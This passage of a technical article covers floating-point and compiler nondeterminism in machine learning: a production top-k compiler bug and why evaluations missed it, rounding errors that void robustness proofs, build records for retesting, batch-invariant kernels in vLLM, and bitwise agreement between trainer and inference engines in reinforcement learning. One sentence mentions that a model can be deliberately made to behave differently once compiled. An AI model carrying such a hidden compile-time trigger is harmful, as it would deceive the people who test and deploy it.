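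In August 2025 they traced the problem to the XLA setting and concluded that XLA was behaving as intended. They rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug. The program used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly. This search should make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but as compiled, it sometimes returned completely wrong tokens for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

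The bug was hard to diagnose because it appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the search and whether debugging tools were on. The code that reproduced it on TPUs also gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The engineers switched to an exact search and moved some additional operations to fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

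Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some outputs by hand and tries the new version on a small group. The company says its evaluations were too noisy to show the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The server error initially affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if every affected answer became wrong, the score of a model with 70 per cent accuracy would fall by only 0.56 points. A benchmark of 1,000 questions could easily miss that drop, because its standard error is about 1.4 points. User complaints did not point to one cause, because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

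Checking that the most probable token was among the candidates would have been a more sensitive test for the search bug than a benchmark. That token must always be included, so a single omission reveals a fault. The test would have had to run on TPUs, at production batch sizes and without the workaround.

### Proofs about real numbers

Formal verification is meant to prove more than any test can, for example that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. Many verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, without rounding. The program that users run does round, so it computes a different function.

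Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point differences can invalidate a proof that a network is robust. They took 32 images from each of two datasets, all of which the verifier MIPVerify had declared robust, and tested five PyTorch convolution implementations, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found a slightly darkened version of the image that the verifier still declared robust, and a change to it within the verified limits that altered the predicted label. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

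The researchers searched for images at the limit of what the verifier could prove, so the failure rate of one quarter does not apply to ordinary images. But a proof is supposed to cover every image in its range, so a single counterexample refutes it.

A proof with a margin can still hold despite rounding. If the top logit provably leads by at least 0.01 on every permitted image, the half-gap rule guarantees the same label in any build whose logits are all within 0.004 of the exact values. Proving the 0.004 limit is hard, because the largest error measured on test images doesn't bound the error on other images, and worst-case bounds for deep networks are usually very loose. Jia and Rinard warn against informal margins, such as verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999.

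Some verifiers account for floating-point rounding, but only to make sure their bounds contain the exact real-number result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call this theoretical soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). Practical soundness means that the bounds contain every output the deployed program can return, given its number formats, hardware, software optimisations, order of operations and any randomness in that order.

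A verifier's bounds can contain the exact result of a sum but not the result a kernel returns. One example is the sum of 2²⁴, 1, 1 and 1 in fp32. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 3, then adds 2²⁴, rounding down for the lower bound and up for the upper bound. Its bounds are 16,777,218 and 16,777,220, which enclose the exact total of 16,777,219. A kernel that adds from left to right returns 16,777,216, which is below the lower bound.

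Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers and found none practically sound. They also proved that bounds calculated for one order of addition can miss the result of another. If the deployed program always adds in the same order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding gives valid bounds. Fusion, autotuning or a new batch size can change that order, and the verifier then has to be run again. Networks that use only small integers avoid the problem because integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow.

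Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately make a model behave differently once compiled.

### What to record and rerun

Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results hold for, which is also good practice for ordinary tests. Jiang's system keeps a detailed record of this kind. For each part of the model, the record lists the kernel, its version and any constant that can change the bits, such as the format of running totals or the number of pieces into which a kernel splits a sum. It has separate entries for reading a prompt, generating text and training. Both engines calculate a short code from the list and check that their codes match. Settings that provably don't affect the bits, such as memory sizes, have their own code and may differ between the engines.

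Few testers need that much detail, but a test report should identify the build well enough for someone else to recreate it:

| What to record | A change that can alter the outputs |
|---|---|
| Weights, model code and prompt template | An intermediate value used a second time moves a kernel boundary |
| Versions of PyTorch, Triton, CUDA, GPU libraries and the serving program | A new release splits long sums differently |
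| Compiler mode, compiler settings and number formats | Someone turns on max-autotune or TF32 |
| Generated kernels and the autotuning cache | A second machine repeats the timing and picks another kernel |
| GPU model, number of GPUs and division of the model among them | The GPUs add partial sums in a different order |
| Batch sizes, padded sizes and text lengths | The library switches to another matrix kernel |
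| Sampling settings and random seed | A different rule breaks a tie |

Final tests are most reliable when they run on the shipped build, through the serving program, on the same type of GPU and with realistic batches. A model tested one prompt at a time may run kernels that are never used in deployment. A reasonable minimum is to test a batch size of 1, a typical size, the largest size and a size that the server has to pad.

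After an update, a tester can decide how much to retest by running a fixed set of prompts through the old and new builds and comparing the logits. If every bit matches, the earlier results still hold for those prompts at those batch sizes. The logits should be saved while the model generates text, because processing a finished text in one pass can use different kernels. If the bits differ, the tester can grade both builds' answers and count how many grades went up and how many went down. Any rerun should start with long reasoning tasks, tests for rare failures and answers with small logit gaps. A formal proof needs repeating after any change to the rounding or the order of operations, unless its bounds already cover the new build.

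Reinforcement learning offers ready-made tools for monitoring. Swift, a training library, can log several measures of mismatch without applying a correction. One is the effective sample size, which for importance ratios w is

1 / E[(w / E[w])²]

where E is the average over samples. It is 1 when all the ratios are equal. If half of them are 0.5 and half are 1.5, it is 0.8, which means that 100 answers carry about as much information as 80.

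Such a monitor has to use the probabilities from the engine that generated the text. In one experiment in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, measures based only on the training engine's recalculated probabilities stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Deployed models need direct checks too. After its incident, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones and would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

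## Making compiled and eager execution agree bit for bit

For some purposes, testing the shipped build is not enough. An engineer looking for a fault in a training run needs to repeat the run exactly, and reinforcement learning is more stable when the engine that writes the answers and the engine that learns from them calculate the same probabilities. Exact agreement can mean any of four things, listed here from the easiest to the hardest to achieve:

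1. The compiled model repeats itself, even after someone compiles it again.
2. An input's result does not depend on the rest of its batch.
3. The compiled model matches eager execution.
4. Two separate frameworks, such as an inference server and a training library, match each other.

### Why one goal does not bring the next

The first three goals are independent of one another. As an example, take the fp32 sum of 2²⁴, 1, 1 and 1, whose total ends in 16, 18 or 20 depending on the order of addition. A program may use one order when an input is alone and another when the same input is part of a batch. Each cell below gives the last two digits for the input alone and then in a batch:

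| Eager | First compilation | Second compilation | The only goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 16 | 18, 20 | 18, 20 | The compiled model repeats itself |
| 16, 16 | 18, 18 | 20, 20 | The batch makes no difference to the compiled model |
| 16, 18 | 16, 18 | 20, 20 | The first compilation matches eager execution |

In the second row, autotuning picked a different kernel after a restart, but each kernel adds in the same order for every batch. In the last row, the first compiled build matches eager execution at both batch sizes, so its output varies with the batch in the same way. The two stop matching once the compiler picks another kernel.

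Two frameworks can agree without matching eager PyTorch by using the same fused kernel. In practice they also need batch invariance, because a server and a training library rarely process the same texts in the same batches.

### Deterministic mode

torch.compile has respected PyTorch's deterministic setting, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, since PyTorch 2.10 came out in January 2026. With the setting on, Inductor stops timing kernels wherever the choice could change the numbers. To decide whether to pad a matrix, for example, it uses a rule that PyTorch's developers derived from earlier measurements. The developers warn that this mode is slower, because a fixed rule sometimes misses the fastest kernel.

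Two compilations then perform the same operations, but eager execution may perform different ones, so the eager and compiled values of cos(log₂(3)) would still differ. The setting also doesn't make different GPU models agree, because Inductor's rules for splitting long sums depend on the number of multiprocessors.

In large training jobs, each machine normally compiles for itself. PyTorch 2.14 added an option to compile once and use the result on every machine. According to PyTorch, the generated source code is then identical on every GPU in the job. This removes one source of differences between machines and saves compilation time. The option is off by default and supports only programs that use one GPU per process.

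Some operations needed their own repair. PyTorch 2.13 gave FlexAttention a deterministic backward pass on NVIDIA GPUs.

### How vLLM removes the effect of the batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each input in the same order whatever the batch size. When a user turns on vLLM's batch-invariant mode, vLLM replaces the standard operations whose order could change:

| Operation | Replacement |
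|---|---|
| Matrix products on A100, L4 and Blackwell GPUs | A Triton kernel that adds the K products for each output tile in a fixed order |
| Matrix products on the H100 | NVIDIA's library, with very little workspace |
| Attention | A kernel that never splits the keys for one query between workers |
| Softmax, means and RMSNorm | Triton kernels that give each row to one block of threads |
| Sums across GPUs | A deterministic communication routine |

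The small workspace on the H100 probably works because it leaves the library no room for the partial sums of a split-K kernel.

In eager mode, vLLM can make most of these replacements without changing the model's code. PyTorch looks up each operation in a table that lists an implementation for each type of hardware, and vLLM puts its own kernels in that table. When the model computes a mean, PyTorch runs vLLM's kernel.

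Batch-invariant kernels also prevent the padding used with CUDA graphs from changing results. If a server pads a batch of five requests to eight so that it can replay a graph captured for eight, the five real requests get the same results as they would without padding.

### A batch-invariant model that stopped being so when compiled

Inductor doesn't use PyTorch's table for operations it compiles itself. It turns a mean directly into a new Triton reduction, so vLLM's replacement never runs.

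*Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, a developer's notes, describes the resulting intermittent failure of a vLLM test. The test generates a text twice with greedy decoding. One run uses speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes three tokens and the main model checks them together, so the main model handles four tokens per step. The other run handles one token per step. With batch invariance on, the two texts should be identical.

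The texts matched in all 20 runs on A100 GPUs. On L4 GPUs they sometimes diverged, once at token 81 and once at token 33. The developer found two gaps in vLLM's coverage. One was that the last layer, which produces the logits, still called the standard matrix library because its code never checked whether batch invariance was on. After the developer fixed this, the texts still diverged, but at one point each run now produced the token that the other had produced before. The fix had therefore changed the arithmetic without removing the cause.

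The other gap, in RMSNorm, existed only in compiled mode. vLLM normally gives Inductor this layer as a series of plain PyTorch operations, so that Inductor can fuse them with neighbouring operations. Inductor's own kernel for the mean gave results that depended on the batch size. The developer made vLLM use its handwritten RMSNorm kernel in the compiled model, and the test then passed consistently. However, Inductor can no longer fuse other operations into that kernel.

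vLLM's main tests of batch invariance had missed the problem because they ran in eager mode on the L4. The 20 passes on the A100 are weak evidence too. Both GPUs use the same replacement kernels, and a comparison of texts notices a difference only if it changes a token. A bitwise comparison of logits would be a stricter test.

In late 2025, vLLM's developers wrote that it could keep batch invariance under torch.compile. The L4 failures show that this was not true on every GPU, and the developers opened a separate issue for the wider problem with compilation and CUDA graphs on GPUs older than the H100. vLLM's task list *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* also has a separate item for supporting both.

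The alternative to keeping handwritten kernels is to make Inductor's kernels batch-invariant. By mid-2026 Inductor had a `batch_invariant` setting, off by default, that is meant to use the same kernel for each example at every batch size. The setting also turns on deterministic mode. Any library kernel the compiled model calls must still be batch-invariant itself.

### Matching eager execution

To match eager execution, a compiled program has to reproduce its roundings, its instructions, its math functions and its order of addition, all at once. Inductor has settings for some of these:

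| Source of difference | What a user can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Missing 16-bit roundings | Turn on `emulate_precision_casts` | Rewritten operators may round in other places |
| Fused multiply-adds and math functions | Use a recent release | Operators that the developers have not yet matched |
| Order of addition in a reduction | Run PyTorch's original kernel | The reduction can't be fused |
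| Choice of matrix kernel | Leave max-autotune off and turn off `shape_padding` | Changes made when the compiler rewrites the graph |
| Random numbers | Turn on `fallback_random` | Slower dropout |

`shape_padding` is on by default. It enlarges some matrices to suit the GPU's tensor cores, and the library may then choose a different kernel from the one eager execution uses.

To match eager execution bit for bit, a compiler would have to round at the boundaries of the original operators and nowhere else. Rounding in other places can change the result. For example, a compiler might rewrite log₂(10) as ln(10) × 1.442695 and round to bf16 after each step. The logarithm, 2.302585, then rounds to 2.296875, and the product, 3.31369, rounds to 3.3125. Eager execution calculates log₂(10) in one operation and rounds the result, 3.321928, to 3.328125.

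PyTorch's developers have removed differences in instructions and math functions between compiled and eager execution one operator at a time, as with `addcdiv` in version 2.12 and the arctangent. No setting makes a generated reduction add numbers in the same order as eager execution, and the main features PyTorch lists for version 2.14, released in September 2026, do not include a general mode for matching eager execution. Eager kernels can also change between PyTorch releases, so developers have to recheck each match after an upgrade.

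The surest way to match eager execution is to generate fewer kernels. Inductor's "lite" mode runs PyTorch's original kernels by default and compiles only the operations the programmer marks. PyTorch's developers created it to guarantee numerical correctness and give users full control. A programmer could mark only operations that move data, or groups whose fused kernel has matched eager execution bit for bit in a test. The `cudagraphs` backend generates no kernels. Both options lose most of the speed gained from fusion.

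Moritz and Dong's fused kernels show that fusion and exact agreement are compatible in principle. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (May 2026) still lists as future work a "bitwise Inductor" that would apply only optimisations that preserve numerical results bit for bit.

### The vLLM and TorchTitan experiment

Two frameworks can avoid most of these difficulties by running the same kernels. In November 2025, the developers of vLLM and TorchTitan, PyTorch's library for training large models, did this for Qwen3 1.7B. They trained the model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers.

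The developers checked every kernel that either framework called in the forward pass, then imported vLLM's batch-invariant kernels into TorchTitan, including fused ones such as RMSNorm with the residual addition. vLLM doesn't use gradients, so the developers wrote a backward pass for each of these operations. The backward pass didn't have to match anything, because the comparison between the two engines covers only token probabilities, which come from the forward pass.

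The KL divergence between the two engines' probabilities was exactly 0 throughout. Over 100 steps, the model also learned faster and reached a higher reward than in a run where the engines used different kernels.

This experiment is good evidence that two frameworks can agree bit for bit, but weaker evidence that the agreement is worth the extra time. The exact run was 2.4 times slower, so the run with mismatched kernels could have completed 240 steps in the time the exact one took for 100. The developers compared rewards at equal step counts rather than equal running times. The experiment also covers only one small model on one machine, with generation and training taking turns, an arrangement that is unusual in large runs.

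TorchTitan and vLLM both ran in eager mode. TorchTitan had no compiled version of the model with matching arithmetic, so the developers turned off compilation in vLLM as well. They also had to keep a copy of the model's code in each framework, and warned that a slight change to either copy could break the match.

LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) mentions a similar result for another pair of frameworks, SGLang and FSDP, also with a KL divergence of exactly 0.

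### Compiled runs and lower costs in 2026

By May 2026, TorchTitan and vLLM shared a single copy of the model's code, and both could compile it. PyTorch timed ten training steps of Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K with eight H100 GPUs. All times are in seconds:

| | Eager | Compiled separately, with CUDA graphs | The same, with batching | Compiled once, with whole-model CUDA graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 24.3 | 79.1 | 84.3 | 47.9 |
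| Generating answers | 262.4 | 22.0 | 17.9 | 5.4 |
| Training | 157.0 | 103.3 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Total | 446.0 | 205.0 | 120.0 | 70.4 |

Compilation accounts for only part of the sixfold speedup. Batching alone cut the training time from 103.3 to 17.8 seconds, and according to PyTorch, much of the gain in generation comes from CUDA graphs.

The post does not establish that the 70-second run was exact. It lists numerical agreement between the trainer and the generator as a finished feature, but it reports no divergence for the compiled runs and still leaves "bitwise Inductor" for later. Compiled support and higher speed have followed, but PyTorch has not shown the two together with a divergence of 0.

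Jiang measured the cost of agreement more directly in August 2026. His system connects vLLM with Megatron, NVIDIA's training library, and also works with vLLM's CUDA graphs. He compared it with the usual version of the same software, training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight H100s:

| Average time per step | Usual version | Matching version | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 591.3 s | 776.6 s | 31.3% |
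| Training | 498.6 s | 591.3 s | 18.6% |
| Whole step | 1,224.6 s | 1,534.0 s | 25.3% |

The models, hardware and baselines differ from those of the 2025 experiment, so the drop from 2.4 times to 1.25 times doesn't measure an improvement in one method. The 1.25 figure does show that exact agreement need not double training time.

Whether exact execution is worth 25 per cent more time depends on how often mismatched runs collapse. Suppose a collapse wastes a whole run, each new attempt has the same probability p of collapsing, and exact runs never collapse. Completing a mismatched run then takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, so exact execution saves time if p is above 20 per cent. For an exact method that takes 2.4 times as long, p would have to be above 58 per cent.

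### Different numbers of GPUs

A trainer and an inference server often split the model across different numbers of GPUs, which changes the order of addition even when every kernel is batch-invariant. Jiang's kernels therefore split each long sum into a fixed number of pieces and always combine them in the same pairs.

Suppose a sum has four pieces, with totals of 2²⁴, 1, 1 and 1. The fixed scheme adds the first piece to the second and the third to the fourth, then adds the two results, which gives 16,777,218. The bits are the same whether one GPU does all three additions or two GPUs each add one pair before combining their results. Without the fixed scheme, a single GPU that added from left to right would get 16,777,216.

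In a mixture-of-experts model, the system also adds the experts' outputs in the order the router lists the experts, not in the order of the GPUs that hold them. It does not install the kernel if it is started with a number of GPUs for which the developers haven't proved a match. At the time of the post, it did not yet support Blackwell GPUs or splitting a long text's attention between GPUs.

### Layers that use two algorithms

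Some newer models replace part of their attention with layers such as Gated DeltaNet, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Software usually processes existing text in large chunks, because GPUs process chunks efficiently, but it must update the summary token by token when generating text. The two algorithms are mathematically equivalent but round differently. Jiang compared one layer's outputs from both algorithms and found a difference as large as 0.25.

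TorchTitan's developers removed the mismatch by updating the summary token by token in the trainer's forward pass too. They reported that this made mathematics tasks two to three times slower and a task that used a computer terminal about five times slower. Jiang's method first calculates the summary at the start of every chunk, then processes the chunks in parallel, token by token within each. During generation, it recalculates the summary at the end of each chunk so that both engines round the same way.

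| Time per layer on an H100 | Usual mixture | Chunks everywhere | Token by token everywhere | Jiang's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 10,240 tokens | 5.18 ms | 5.18 ms | 22.86 ms | 7.39 ms |
| Reading five prompts of 2,048 tokens | 0.84 ms | 0.84 ms | 3.64 ms | 1.41 ms |
| Generating one token for each of 256 texts | 0.06 ms | 2.24 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.08 ms |
| Same bits in both engines | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

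Each of the simpler exact methods makes at least one stage several times slower. Jiang's method takes 38 to 67 per cent longer than the usual mixture at every stage, but the whole training step takes only 25 per cent longer because it includes other work.

### Cheaper alternatives

Computing in fp32 makes the differences much smaller but doesn't make the outputs bit-identical. Rounding the final outputs to bf16 would hide most of the remaining differences, but not all. For example, 1.0039061 and 1.0039064 round to 1 and 1.0078125. Using fp32 also increases the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 to 28 gigabytes, and TF32 has to stay off. In reinforcement learning, both the training and inference engines have to use fp32, because Hugging Face found that using it only in the trainer can widen the mismatch between them.

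ezyang suggests a more selective option, writing only the sensitive parts of the eager code in fp32. In the residual-stream example, both programs would then normalise 257. The two programs can still add terms in different orders in reductions and matrix products.

In reinforcement learning, users can also keep the mismatch and correct for it with the capped importance ratio that Yao and colleagues proposed. This works with fast kernels in both sampling and training, but it did not prevent collapse in all of the training experiments.

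Making a deployed model match eager execution exactly is rarely worthwhile. A company that tests the compiled build it ships doesn't need an eager version with identical outputs. If it must reproduce a particular answer later, for example to investigate a complaint, it needs a repeatable program, batch-invariant kernels, the saved build and the same type of GPU. An exact match with eager execution is most useful to compiler developers, because any difference then points to a change they didn't intend.
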